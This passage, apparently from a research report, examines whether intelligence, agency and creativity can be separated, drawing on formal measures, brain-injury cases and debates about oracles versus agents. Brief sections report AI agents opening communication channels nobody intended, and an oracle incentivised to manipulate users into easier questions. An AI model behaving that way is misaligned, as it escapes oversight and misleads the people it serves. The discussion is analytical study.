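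The score also depends on which variables the tester chooses. Any system that behaves in a fixed way looks maximally directed towards its own actions, so it would be pointless to measure how far a language model pursues the text it produces. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) examines this and other measures and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The dependence on variables alone doesn't support that conclusion. Once the tester has chosen cheese as the variable, a mouse's score for pursuing it is a fact about the mouse, just as a car has a definite speed relative to the road.

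### A causal test for agents

MEG requires the tester to try out different behaviours in the environment, but it scores how the mouse currently behaves. *Agents and Devices*, by Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), also works from behaviour, using Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that an object is an agent pursuing an objective rather than a device with a fixed response to each input. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that such a method can mistake an object for an agent because it happens to suit an objective. For example, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is perfect for stopping the flow of water, even though the rock isn't trying to stop it.

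"Discovering Agents" proposes that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock in a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

Another mouse, standing on ice between two squares, illustrates the test. It reaches the square it tries for 75% of the time and otherwise slips to the opposite one. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it tries to go left, the chance is 0.3. So it should try to go right.

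The experimenter now moves the cheese so that it is on the right only 10% of the time, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. If the mouse switches to going left, its choice depends on where the cheese is. To check that it switched in order to reach the cheese, the experimenter repeats the change in a version where the mouse's choice no longer affects where it ends up. An agent has no reason to switch in that version, so a mouse that still switches is responding to the cheese in some other way.

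With a further change, the test can identify which outcome the mouse wants for its own sake, as well as whether the mouse is an agent. If the mouse also adapts to changes in how slippery the ice is, but stops doing so once its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, then it cared about its position only as a means of getting the cheese.

The results for machines are less intuitive. If someone alters a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat works as before and makes the room colder, so by this test it is not an agent. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because designers who knew about the change would have built it differently. Similarly, a frozen game-playing network, which can no longer learn, is generally not an agent, but the process that trained it is. Chollet likewise attributes intelligence to the training process rather than the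 finished network. A frozen network could still pass the test if its input included information about the change and it responded accordingly.

The resemblance to Chollet's view makes it harder to separate agency from intelligence. To pass the causal test, a system has to notice that its actions have new effects and work out what to do instead, which takes some intelligence. Kenton and colleagues' proof that their method finds the right agents assumes, among other things, that every agent responds optimally to each change. A slow-witted mouse that wanted the cheese but never worked out that the cheese had moved would look much like the rock, so the test is better at confirming agency than at ruling it out.

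### A theory that makes intelligence a kind of agency

A preprint by Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, treats both attributes in one framework. It uses two standard quantities. Entropy, H, is the amount of uncertainty in something, and mutual information, MI, is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If S is what a system observes, A is its action and S′ is the outcome, the central measure is:

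P = MI(S, A; S′) / (H(S) + H(A) + H(S′))

P, which the paper calls bi-predictability, is the fraction of the total information in the interaction that the observation and action share with the outcome. The paper proves that P cannot exceed 0.5 outside quantum physics. A simulated double pendulum, which takes no actions, came close to that limit at about 0.47. Trained agents controlling a simulated running animal averaged 0.33.

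Hafez and colleagues define a system as having agency if its observations don't completely determine its actions, its actions affect the outcome, and predicting the outcome from the observation and action is harder or easier than working backwards from the outcome. To be intelligent, a system must have agency, learn, monitor its own P and, when P deteriorates, change what it can observe, do or bring about. They conclude that current AI has agency and learns but is not intelligent.

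This conclusion is almost the reverse of the usual description of a chatbot as clever but passive, and it follows largely from the paper's definitions. Intelligence is defined to include agency, so a pure predictor cannot be intelligent. In the paper's tables, a system also meets the self-monitoring condition only if it calculates P, a quantity the paper itself introduces.

The conditions for agency also give odd results. The table below applies them to MacDermott and colleagues' corridor mouse, where S is the position of the cheese and S′ is whether the mouse gets it. The figures for P are this report's own calculations from the formula.

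| Behaviour of the mouse | MEG | P | Agency according to Hafez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0 | No |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0.27 | Yes |
| Moves at random | 0 | 0.33 | Yes |

The mouse that always gets the cheese fails the first condition because what it sees determines what it does. It also fails the second because it never makes a wrong move, so the data lack the variation needed to show that its moves matter. The random mouse meets every condition. By the same reasoning, a language model would lose its agency if a developer switched off the randomness in its choice of words.

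P may still be useful for detecting faults. The experimenters disturbed the simulated running animals in 168 trials, for example by changing gravity or adding noise to the animals' observations. Monitoring P and related quantities detected about 89% of the disturbances, compared with 44% for monitoring reward, and detected them sooner. This supports using P as a warning signal, but it doesn't show that the three conditions capture what most people mean by agency.

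### Creativity as compression progress

The best-known formula connected with creativity comes from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. His idea is that something is interesting to a learner while it is helping the learner to find a pattern. Finding a pattern makes it possible to describe the same data more briefly, so he measures interest by how much shorter the description becomes:

compression progress = C_old(h) − C_new(h)

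Here h is everything the learner has observed so far, C_old(h) is the number of bits it needed to store h before its latest learning step, and C_new(h) is the number it needs afterwards.

Some invented figures illustrate this. A recording of static takes a million bits to store however long the learner studies it, so the progress is zero. A nursery rhyme the learner knows by heart takes 1,000 bits before and after another hearing, so the progress is again zero. A new piece of music might take 8,000 bits at first and 5,000 once the learner has noticed how the theme returns, so the progress is 3,000 bits. The formula therefore favours things that are neither random nor already familiar, whereas a system that sought only novelty could listen to static forever.

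Schmidhuber extends this from curiosity to creativity by adding a controller that chooses actions expected to bring more progress. In his account, artists and scientists do much the same when they make or look for data with patterns they have not yet learnt.

The main objection is that compression progress measures how new a result is to the learner, not whether it is valuable to anyone. A child who notices that the digits of any multiple of nine add up to a multiple of nine may make a lot of progress. This might be creative in Boden's psychological sense, since the idea is new to the child, but the child would score the same for finding a pattern in the serial numbers of old bus tickets. Conversely, a program that tests a million compounds by a fixed procedure may find a valuable new drug without learning anything, so its progress would be zero.

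One reply is that finding patterns is itself valuable. This is fairly convincing for science, where a single law of gravity replaces separate descriptions of falling apples and orbiting moons. It is less convincing for a chair or a recipe, whose value depends mainly on how the chair feels to sit on or how the food tastes. Even in science, a law is valuable partly because other people can use it, and the formula doesn't refer to other people.

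Compression progress is also hard to separate from intelligence. Legg and Hutter point out that compressing data well is mathematically equivalent to predicting it well, so C measures how well the learner predicts what it has seen, and progress is how much that ability improves. A learner that already had the shortest possible description of everything it had observed would make no further progress on those observations, however intelligent it was. But C and progress are still two measurements of the same ability, and the controller that looks for progress adds agency as well.

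### Three routes to the same number of discoveries

Another approach is to count how many new and valuable things a system produces. The following made-up model shows why the count by itself says little about the attributes behind it:

discoveries a day = attempts launched × share that are new × chance that a new one is good × chance of recognising a good one

Roughly, the number of attempts reflects agency, the next two factors reflect creativity, and recognising a good result reflects intelligence. Suppose three researchers have these profiles.

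| Researcher | Attempts a day | Share that are new | Chance that a new one is good | Chance of recognising it | Discoveries a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 100 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 |
| Ben | 10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 |
| Clara | 10 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.045 |

Anna, Ben and Clara each make a discovery about every 22 days, so a test based only on finished discoveries could not distinguish them. Anna is extremely industrious but mostly repeats what others have done. Ben tries a tenth as many things as Anna, but the proportion that are new is ten times as high. Clara is the most original of the three but fails to notice more than half of her good results.

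Other evidence could distinguish the three. A record of their attempts would distinguish Anna from Ben. Giving each of them an assistant who recognises every good result would distinguish Clara from the other two, because her output would rise to 0.1 a day while theirs would rise only to 0.05. Doubling everyone's attempts would not distinguish them, since it would double all three totals.

The working definition of creativity concerns what a system produces, so it matters whether we measure production per day or per attempt. Leaving recognition aside, Anna and Ben are equally creative per day, and Clara is twice as creative as either. Per attempt, Clara is 20 times as creative as Anna. Measuring per attempt separates the attributes better, because a system could raise its daily creativity just by working longer hours.

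The model assumes that each factor stays the same when another changes, which is probably not quite true. If Anna tried 1,000 things a day, she would probably repeat herself more. A researcher who is good at recognising promising results may also use that ability to decide what to try, in which case intelligence would raise the chance that a new attempt is good.

### Choosing what to observe

The cleanest separation in the mathematics is between AIXI's predictor and its planner, but it is less clean when the planner's actions affect the predictor's data. The guarantee for Solomonoff induction covers only its predictions of the observations it receives, and those observations may be a poor basis for predicting other things.

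Suppose a 1,000-metre cable has a break, and a test at any point shows whether the break lies to the left or the right. Someone who can choose where to test starts in the middle and keeps halving the remaining stretch, which locates the break to within a metre after 10 tests. Someone who only gets results from random points would typically need about 2,000 tests to do as well. Both could draw conclusions from the results flawlessly, so the difference comes from choosing what to find out.

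Sometimes even unlimited observation is not enough to learn whether an action helps. A predictor might study records from a hospital where doctors give a strong drug mainly to the sickest patients, but the records omit how sick each patient was. It may correctly learn that patients who get the drug die more often without learning whether the drug helps. Giving the drug to patients at random would settle the question. Genewein and colleagues mention the general limitation that observing others can be insufficient for learning how to make decisions.

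A good predictor doesn't have to be an agent. A technician can choose where to test the cable and pass the results to a program that only draws conclusions, and doctors can run the trial and hand over the data. The combined system needs some agency, but the technician or doctors can supply it. This arrangement is harder to maintain when the best next test depends on the predictor's current uncertainty, because whoever chooses the tests has to keep checking its output. If an engineer automates the choice to save time, the predictor becomes part of a system that selects actions towards a goal.

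AIXI is already like this. According to Genewein and colleagues, it explores without a separate instruction, because reducing its uncertainty helps it earn more reward later. How much it explores therefore depends on how far ahead it plans. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round with one that spends 80 rounds experimenting, at an average of 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds the first has 90 and the second has 36, but after 1,000 rounds the first has 900 and the second 936. A planner that counted only the reward from the first 100 rounds would have no reason to experiment for so long, and its predictor might never receive the observations that would reveal the better option.

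## Can there be intelligence without agency?

AIXI's predictor forecasts without acting, but it exists only in theory. The nearest human example is a rare condition called auto-activation deficit. Patients can often reason well when asked, but do almost nothing on their own.

### Auto-activation deficit

*Auto-Activation Deficit* (Laplane and Dubois, 2001) describes the condition as a loss of spontaneous mental activity that outside stimulation can completely reverse. It affects thought, feeling and behaviour, and follows damage to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain with strong connections to the frontal lobes. Patients typically report that their minds are empty when nothing stimulates them.

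Scientific American's *Drowning Mr. M* describes a patient who dived into his swimming pool, took a couple of strokes and stopped. He sank to the bottom, knowing that he was drowning and that a few kicks would bring him back up, but he couldn't bring himself to kick. When his daughter dived in to save him, the sight of her roused him and he swam to the surface. Within a few weeks he was spending whole days in bed, and his family had to remind him to eat, dress and wash. He turned out to have two large brain tumours, one pressing on his basal ganglia. An 18-year-old woman with the same condition sat on a beach for hours after the shade had moved. She felt the heat but stayed where she was and got second-degree burns.

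These patients have very little agency by the working definition, because they need a prompt for almost everything. Their intelligence seems much better preserved. According to Scientific American, they pass intelligence and memory tests as long as the examiner keeps urging them on. In *Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia*, Laplane, Baulac and colleagues (1984) found normal intellectual capacities in three patients whose condition followed toxic brain damage. Laplane, Levasseur and colleagues describe eight patients with inertia and loss of drive whose intellectual function was preserved.

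Scientific American also reports that patients cannot comprehend the consequences of doing nothing. That would be a failure of prediction, and so of intelligence. But this is hard to reconcile with the case of Mr. M, who knew what would happen if he didn't kick.

Detailed scores complicate the picture. *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* (Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues, 2019) describes LD, a 26-year-old kitchen aide who lost all initiative after a heroin overdose stopped his circulation. Four months later he was so inert that he completed only some of the tests. He completed them all at 15 months and again at 36 months, by which time much of his drive had returned. He was choosing films to watch and shopping regularly, and his scores for loss of drive and emotional indifference had improved by about 75%.

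| Test | Typical score | LD at 15 months | LD at 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raven's matrices (choosing the piece that completes a pattern) | 100 ± 15 | 99 | 92 |
| Verbal part of an IQ test | 100 ± 15 | 79 | 84 |
| Words recalled without cues | 39 ± 5 | 15 | 13 |
| Words recalled with or without cues | 46 ± 2 | 40 | 40 |
| Words listed for a given letter | 16 ± 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Words listed for a given category | 23 ± 5 | 8 | 15 |

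At 15 months, LD had an average score on Raven's matrices, a standard test of reasoning, but he started almost nothing by himself. When his drive came back, his score fell by seven points, which may well be noise. So his agency changed a great deal while this kind of reasoning hardly changed, which is half of what practical separability requires.

LD's intelligence was not intact, however. He was below average on the verbal test, and he had lasting trouble with planning and memory. He did very badly on tasks that required him to run the search himself, such as listing words for a letter or recalling words unaided. Raven's matrices, by contrast, gave him a definite problem, and cues helped him search his memory. Perhaps some of what we call intelligence depends on being able to start and direct one's own thoughts. The later scores support this only in part, because LD listed more words once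 his drive had returned but recalled no more of them unaided. Riveros and colleagues explain his low scores differently. They think that upper parts of the basal ganglia mostly serve cognition and lower parts serve motivation, and that LD's worst damage was in the upper parts.

They cite two earlier patients with roughly opposite patterns of damage and symptoms. One had damage to the lower part of the globus pallidus, a structure in the basal ganglia, and lost initiative without developing problems in planning or controlling attention. The other had damage to the upper part and developed those problems without losing initiative. Planning and control of attention are only part of intelligence, but these cases suggest that the ability to make a plan and the motivation to carry it out depend on partly different circuits.

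Not every passive patient is evidence that intelligence can exist without agency. *Apathy and the functional anatomy of the prefrontal cortex-basal ganglia circuits* distinguishes apathy caused by failures of self-activation from apathy caused by difficulty working out a plan. Someone who does nothing because he cannot work out what to do has lost some intelligence along with his agency. Strokes can also damage both at once. *Disrupted Auto-Activation, Dysexecutive and Confabulating Syndrome* (De Witte, Engelborghs and colleagues, 2008) describes a patient who had auto-activation deficit, executive problems and false memories.

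It is less clear what these patients lack. One hypothesis, in *Disconnecting force from money*, is that they cannot turn an expected reward into effort. An experiment tests this by comparing how hard patients squeeze a hand grip when they are told how hard to squeeze and when a harder squeeze wins more money. The hypothesis fits KD, a 41-year-old man in *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions*. After two small strokes he lost his job and then lacked the impetus to claim unemployment benefit. He had loved music, but after moving flat he "couldn't be bothered" to set up his music system. A drug acting on the dopamine system restored his response to rewards. LD, however, had taken levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, with no visible benefit.

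Other people with brain injuries keep their goals and lose only the ability to start acting on them. According to *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury*, they often talk about their plans and know what they want to do. Patients like Mr. M, who had stopped making plans altogether, lack goals as well as action. Both kinds of patient have low agency.

These cases show that intelligence can outlast agency, but not whether it can develop without agency. Every patient had grown up as an ordinary active person, and had presumably acquired most of their intelligence by exploring, asking questions and trying things.

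### Ability and initiative in the general population

Brain damage can separate two things that normally go together. Psychologists study whether intelligence and agency normally go together by comparing people's test scores with their answers to questionnaires about behaviour.

The questionnaires closest to agency measure proactive personality, which is roughly a tendency to bring about change rather than wait for it. Fuller and Marler's *Change driven by nature* (2009) pools 313 correlations from 107 studies and finds that more proactive people tend to perform better at work and have more successful careers. More intelligent people also tend to do better at work, but *Employee proactivity in organizations*, a meta-analysis of 103 samples, finds evidence that proactive personality, personal initiative, speaking up and taking charge are all distinct from general mental ability.

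Conscientiousness, the tendency to be organised and hard-working, is a less exact match for agency because a conscientious person may just follow instructions well. *Conscientiousness and Cognitive Abilities* (2023) tested six correlations between parts of conscientiousness and cognitive ability, and found only two statistically significant, those for order and achievement striving. Achievement striving is the part most like agency, so it would be rash to conclude that ability and drive are wholly unrelated.

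Correlations between personality and ability are often small in large samples. Stanek and Ones (2023), in *Intelligence-Personality Relations*, estimate a correlation of −0.08 between general mental ability and neuroticism, from samples totalling about 403,000 people. For the tendency to depression, which often reduces initiative, the estimate is −0.18. Neither trait measures agency, so these figures are only a guide to how strongly intelligence and agency might be related.

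Even if ability and initiative are weakly correlated, many people could be above average in one and below average in the other. Suppose both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.1. Of every 100 people with above-average ability, about 47 would have below-average initiative. With a correlation of 0.3, about 40 would. Clever people who start little would be common in either case, though few would be nearly as passive as Mr. M.

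The correlations may be misleading for two reasons. First, as Kyllonen and Kell (2018) point out in *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability*, personality affects how people perform on ability tests, and ability affects how they answer personality questionnaires. Someone with little drive may give up on the hard items and so look less intelligent than they are, which could raise the correlation. Second, much of the research on proactivity is on employees. People low in both ability and initiative are probably less likely to have jobs, so leaving them out may lower the correlation.

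### An intelligence forklift

Language models are a better test of whether intelligence can develop without agency, because they acquire most of their knowledge by predicting text. In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that such models could become extremely intelligent without being agents.

Barak says people naturally expect more intelligence always to bring more agency because our ancestors became more able to choose their own goals as they became more intelligent. He then compares intelligence to physical strength. The strongwoman Olga Liashchuk can carry a 300-kilogram yoke for 24 metres in under 20 seconds. Barak is much weaker, but he is stronger than she is when he drives a forklift. If we measure strength by what it gets done, this strength belongs to the driver and the forklift together. The forklift supplies nearly all of it, but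 the driver decides where the load goes.

Language models might do the same for thinking. When Barak wrote, developers devoted the vast majority of a model's computing resources to training it to continue sequences, such as passages of text. Many problems fit that form. A maths question followed by its solution is a sequence, and so is a list of symptoms followed by a diagnosis. A model that kept getting better at continuing sequences would therefore keep getting better at solving problems, without the task ever requiring it to have a goal of its own.

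People can still turn a model into an agent by training it further, or just by asking it to behave like one, and he doesn't say that such agents would be harmless. But he claims that most of an agent's intelligence would come from a part that is not itself an agent, and that many other agents could use the same part. He infers that we are more likely to see many agents with competing aims than a single dominant one, and adds that this might not be any safer.

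The analogy is useful because it puts the two attributes in different places. Mr. M and his family are similar, in that a relative tells him dinner is ready and he can do the rest. But a forklift has nothing like a driver inside it, whereas a model trained on human writing has to predict what people with goals would write next, which makes it unusually easy to turn into an agent. The share of computing spent on prediction is also a poor guide to how much agency a model has. A thermostat is a tiny part of the cost of a heating system but controls when the heating comes on. Mr. M's tumours affected a small part of his brain but took away almost all of his initiative. A short period of extra training could, in principle, increase a model's agency by a similarly large amount.

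### An oracle that only answers

In 2026 *Nature* published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who argue that current AI systems already have general intelligence. One objection they consider is that language models lack agency. The philosophy news site Daily Nous hosts a discussion of their reply under *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*

Chen and his co-authors grant that language models do not form independent goals or act unprompted, and that even coding agents typically start work only when a user sets them a task. But they argue that intelligence does not require autonomy, by which they mean something closer to agency on the working definitions. They think the Oracle of Delphi, understood as a system that gives accurate answers but only when asked, would clearly count as intelligent.

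Will Conner, a commenter who says he is no expert, objects to this argument. He describes a view he finds plausible, that anything with general intelligence must be able to transfer knowledge between fields, form new goals in response to new situations, and pursue those goals adaptively. Someone who holds this view will deny that the oracle has general intelligence, so the example cannot persuade them. The comment in *Nature* adds that humans happen to have both attributes, which makes them easy to confuse, and that autonomy matters for moral responsibility. Conner replies that neither remark addresses the objection, and he seems right. The remarks might explain why people would wrongly think that intelligence requires agency, but they don't show that this belief is wrong.

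Conner goes too far in claiming that, on this position, language models could not have general intelligence even in principle. That would follow only if nobody could give a language model agency, but developers can add memory, tools and repeated turns.

Going through his list gives the oracle a better defence. It can transfer knowledge between fields, since people may ask it about anything. It can also work out which goals would suit a new situation if someone describes the situation and asks. Adaptive pursuit seems the hardest item for it to satisfy. Suppose a shipwrecked sailor asks the oracle every hour what to do next, tells it what has happened since, and follows its advice. If the raft leaks, the oracle changes its advice. The oracle does all the adapting that requires thought, while the sailor asks the questions and does the rowing. The oracle lacks the tendency to go on without him,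 but it is hard to see why that tendency should count as part of how well it thinks.

The defence works for intelligence, but possibly not for general intelligence, which the comment defines as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Another commenter, Daniel Story, points out that a disembodied alien could be intelligent and still fail this definition because it lacks abilities such as motor control. The same point applies to agency, since running a research project for a year is arguably a cognitive task, and the oracle cannot do it unless somebody keeps asking it questions. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) also criticises the comment for moving from general intelligence to artificial general intelligence as though the terms were interchangeable.

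The *Nature* comment also mentions Stephen Hawking, whose intelligence was undiminished although he communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. His case is a reasonable argument that intelligence does not require much bodily movement. It does not show that intelligence can exist without agency, because Hawking had plenty of agency despite his limited means of acting. The oracle, by contrast, has no inclination to act.

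Philosopher Tim Maudlin raises a different worry on the same page, that good answers don't prove intelligence. A large enough look-up table could in principle store a suitable reply to everything anyone might type, and nobody would call the table intelligent. This is a reason not to judge the oracle by its answers alone, and it is a problem for the working definition, which is based mainly on how well a system solves problems. But it gives no reason to think that the table lacks intelligence because it lacks agency. If someone added suitable movements to the table and used it to control a robot, the robot would appear to pursue goals but would be no more intelligent than the original table.

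Marcus' *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* argues that success on benchmarks does not amount to general intelligence, since benchmarks test specific abilities under controlled conditions. Benchmarks also give the system the problem to solve, so high scores are evidence of intelligence in the narrow sense but little evidence of whether the system would have looked for the problem itself.

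### Intelligence as steering

Some people would reject the idea of the oracle because they think of intelligence as the ability to steer the world towards chosen outcomes. The definitions given by McCarthy and by Legg and Hutter have roughly this form, which makes agency part of intelligence. Barak reports a widespread belief that the more intelligence something has, the more it can affect its environment.

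Chess shows why the idea is attractive. We call a chess program strong because it reaches checkmate whatever its opponent tries. If it evaluated every position perfectly but chose its moves at random, it would lose to a beginner.

However, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses the same chess example to illustrate agency, which it defines as goal-directed behaviour that consistently steers outcomes towards specific targets despite obstacles. When one group defines intelligence almost the same way another defines agency, they may disagree only about terminology.

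One way to find out is to describe a case without using either word and see whether any disagreement remains. Both sides can agree that Mr. M, at the bottom of his pool, was able to work out how to reach the surface but did not do it until his daughter appeared. They disagree only about whether to call him intelligent before she did. On the steering view, the answer depends on what steering means, and both readings are awkward. If it means actually bringing outcomes about, Mr. M's intelligence vanished when he stopped swimming and returned a few seconds later. If it means being able to bring them about once something prompts you, he was intelligent throughout. But then an oracle that can produce an excellent plan on request has most of what the definition requires, and nothing has to act unprompted to count as intelligent.

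Whether to call the oracle intelligent is therefore largely a verbal question. There is also a substantive disagreement about whether anything could solve very hard problems without steering at least its own thinking. A mathematician trying to prove a theorem has to choose which approach to try, notice when it is going nowhere, and remember to come back to a more promising idea. She is selecting actions towards a goal over time, although the actions are thoughts. If all hard problems are like this, a system that solves them needs some agency even if it never touches the outside world. LD's trouble with tasks that required him to direct his own search supports this view, but only weakly, because of the separate damage to his planning.

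The argument is fairly convincing, but it establishes only a modest amount of agency. The goal comes from whoever asked the question, and the steering can stop when the answer is finished. A chess program may examine millions of positions to choose a move without having any preference about playing another game. Such a system has more agency than a look-up table but much less than a person who decides to take up chess.

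The steering view may also affect what people predict about future systems. People who regard intelligence and goal-pursuit as one ability will expect a system that becomes extremely good at answering questions to start pursuing its own aims, while those impressed by the oracle will expect this only if training rewards it.

### The pressure to turn tools into agents

Even if intelligence can be separated from agency, the separation may not last. The essayist Gwern Branwen made the best-known case for this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He argues that a system that acts for itself will be faster and cheaper than a tool that only gives advice, because the tool has to wait for a person to read the advice and act on it. He also argues that a system will learn and reason better if it can choose which data to learn from, which calculations to run and when to look something up. If so, people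 who wanted only the most intelligent tool would still end up building an agent.

The economic advantage of letting a model work unchecked could be large. Suppose, as an invented example, that a job takes 200 steps and a model needs five seconds for each. Working alone, the model finishes in about 17 minutes. If a person spends two minutes checking every step, the job takes about seven hours, nearly all of it the person's time, so a firm would need a strong reason to keep the checks.

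*The AI Risk Spectrum* adds that many customers want an outcome, such as a more efficient factory or a finished research project, rather than an answer. A system that responds to one prompt at a time leaves most of the work to them. The paper concludes that tools "naturally evolve" towards agency. The phrase is a little misleading, because the change depends on what developers choose to build and customers choose to buy, and either group could choose differently.

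Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) gives three reasons why AI development might lead to systems that make and carry out plans and understand the wider effects of gaining or losing power. First, these abilities are useful for many of the tasks people want done. Second, building systems that have them may be the most efficient way to do those tasks, even where another way exists. Third, it may be difficult to prevent the abilities from developing in any sufficiently sophisticated system.

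Carlsmith also lists considerations on the other side. The AI systems of the time mostly lacked these abilities, which might indicate what kind of system will matter most economically. Some developers may also hesitate to build systems that could have moral status because they can plan.

Of his three pressures, only the difficulty of preventing agency would make intelligence and agency hard to separate in practice, because developers who tried to raise intelligence alone would get agency whether they wanted it or not. If agency is merely useful or efficient, most of the intelligent systems that people build may be agents, but people could still build ones that aren't. The difficulty of prevention is also the hardest of the three to find evidence for, since developers deliberately built in nearly all the agency that current systems have.

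Recent systems show how much agency developers can deliberately build into AI. Genewein and colleagues describe groups of AI agents that receive a goal, an automatic scoring system and a lot of computing power. When the standard approaches fail, the agents have regularly started to coordinate and try others, sometimes opening communication channels that nobody intended them to have. In a sense they still act only when a user triggers a task, as the *Nature* comment puts it, but a single trigger can now set off a lot of unprompted activity. Because developers trained and equipped these systems to work as agents, their behaviour doesn't show that agency appears by itself in a system that only predicts.

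### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals in the world. To specify what they would remove, they divide agency into three "pillars": goal-directedness, intelligence and affordances (a system's means of acting). Each is a matter of degree, and they call something agentic if it has all three.

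People who hope to separate intelligence from agency can consistently make intelligence a part of agency. On their definition, an agent must have some intelligence, but a system could have any amount of intelligence and still not be an agent because it has no goals. The steering view instead makes agency a part of intelligence, which would rule out a Scientist AI by definition.

The pillars also help to distinguish cases that people tend to group together as "intelligent but unable to act".

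| Case | Goal-directedness | Intelligence | Affordances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mr. M, left alone | Very little | Largely kept | Kept |
| Stephen Hawking | Plenty | Very high | Few, mainly text and speech |
| The oracle | None of its own | High | Only its answers |

Bengio and colleagues focus on removing goal-directedness and limiting affordances, though they also consider limiting intelligence in systems built for narrow purposes. Limiting affordances is easier to check, because an engineer can list the tools a program can use, but it seems to be the weaker safeguard. A goal-directed system confined to text can still ask people to act for it, and Stephen Hawking achieved a great deal with text and speech. Removing goals would address the problem more directly, provided that someone could tell whether a system has any.

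### An oracle that affects what it predicts

Genewein and colleagues conclude that, in theory, artificial general intelligence does not have to be an agent. An oracle, for example, might answer questions at a superhuman level without pursuing any goals. They nevertheless expect the systems with the most impact to be fully autonomous agents. Human feedback is slow and expensive, so there is constant pressure to do without it.

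They mainly describe pressure towards autonomy, and a weather model that publishes its forecasts automatically has plenty of autonomy but very little agency. The pressure favours agency only where the unsupervised work involves choosing what to do next. Much valuable work does, including most research and management, but demand for plain prediction is also large and seems unlikely to disappear.

Genewein and colleagues also doubt that an oracle in regular use would lack agency. Its answers are actions, because people read them and behave differently. If it aims to minimize its future prediction errors, it has an incentive to make the world more predictable or to manipulate its users into asking easier questions.

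Suppose depositors take an oracle's published forecasts about their bank seriously. If it forecasts survival, they stay calm and the bank survives 90% of the time. If it forecasts failure, they rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails 95% of the time. Training that rewards accurate forecasts will therefore favour forecasting failure, and a sound bank will usually fail. This can happen without the oracle wanting anything. Its training has selected the output that brings about the best score, which is a small step towards steering outcomes.

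Genewein and colleagues discuss a proposal to make systems "myopic", so that they optimise only for immediate rewards or over short periods. This should reduce the incentive to cultivate predictable users, which increases reward only over many questions. Myopia would not help the bank if the single forecast and its outcome fall within the period that counts. A developer could instead seal some forecasts, so that nobody reads them before the outcome is known, and train the oracle only on those. A sealed forecast cannot start a run on the bank, so the oracle would gain nothing by predicting one. But its forecasts would then describe what would happen if nobody read them, and a regulator who published one would have to work out separately how depositors would react.

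## Can there be agency with little intelligence?

Agency can exist with very little intelligence, at least in a simple form. A bacterium swims towards food all its life without instructions from anyone, though it cannot answer a question. It is roughly the reverse of an oracle, which can answer almost anything but never acts on its own initiative. It is less clear whether more demanding kinds of agency, such as carrying out a plan over a year, are possible without much intelligence.

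### A thermostat, a bacterium and a learning program

A thermostat senses only the temperature of the air around it. Its goal, if it has one, is to keep the room at the temperature its owner has chosen, say 20°C. It turns the heating on when the room is colder than that and off when the room is warm enough, so it can make up for an open window or a roomful of guests. But it cannot learn, so if someone lights a lamp beside it every evening, the warm air near the lamp will keep the heating off and leave the rest of the room cold every time.

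The bacterium *E. coli* senses the concentration of certain chemicals, including some sugars. It swims in a straight line for about a second, tumbles, and sets off again in a random direction. If the concentration is higher than it was a few seconds earlier, it delays its next tumble. Suppose it can swim only up or down a sugar gradient, and its runs last two seconds when the sugar is increasing and one second when it is decreasing. It then spends two-thirds of its time swimming up and one-third swimming down, so on average it climbs at a third of its swimming speed without working out where the sugar is.

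The bacterium's goal is less arbitrary than the thermostat's. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) point out in *Transforming Agency* that its own metabolism makes some chemicals good for it, because they keep it going, and others bad, because they damage it. But *E. coli* also climbs gradients of some chemicals that it cannot use as food, and an individual does not seem to learn about them from experience.

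A simple reinforcement-learning program learns from rewards. Imagine one that moves a dot along a simulated corridor of three squares, with food just beyond square 3. The program senses which square the dot is on and gets a reward of 1 when the dot reaches the food. For each square it stores two numbers, which estimate how good it is to move left and how good it is to move right. They all start at zero. It usually makes the move with the higher number and occasionally makes a random one. After each move it updates the number for that move:

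new value = old value + 0.5 × (reward + 0.9 × best value at the next square − old value)

The 0.5 sets how fast it learns, and the 0.9 makes later rewards count slightly less than immediate ones. If the dot happens to go straight to the food three times in a row, the values for moving right change like this:

| | From square 1 | From square 2 | From square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one trip | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
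| After two trips | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| After three trips | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.875 |

After three trips the program favors moving right from square 1, although that move itself has never earned a reward. If someone moves the food to the other end, repeated trips without food will lower these numbers and the program will eventually change direction. But it can learn only what fits in its table, so it could not learn to follow a light that came on at whichever end had the food.

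### Two accounts of agency

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, give three criteria for being an agent. They call a system interactive if it responds to a stimulus by changing state, autonomous if it can change state without a stimulus, and adaptable if it can change the rules by which its state changes. They apply all three criteria at a chosen "level of abstraction", which is the set of features of the system being observed.

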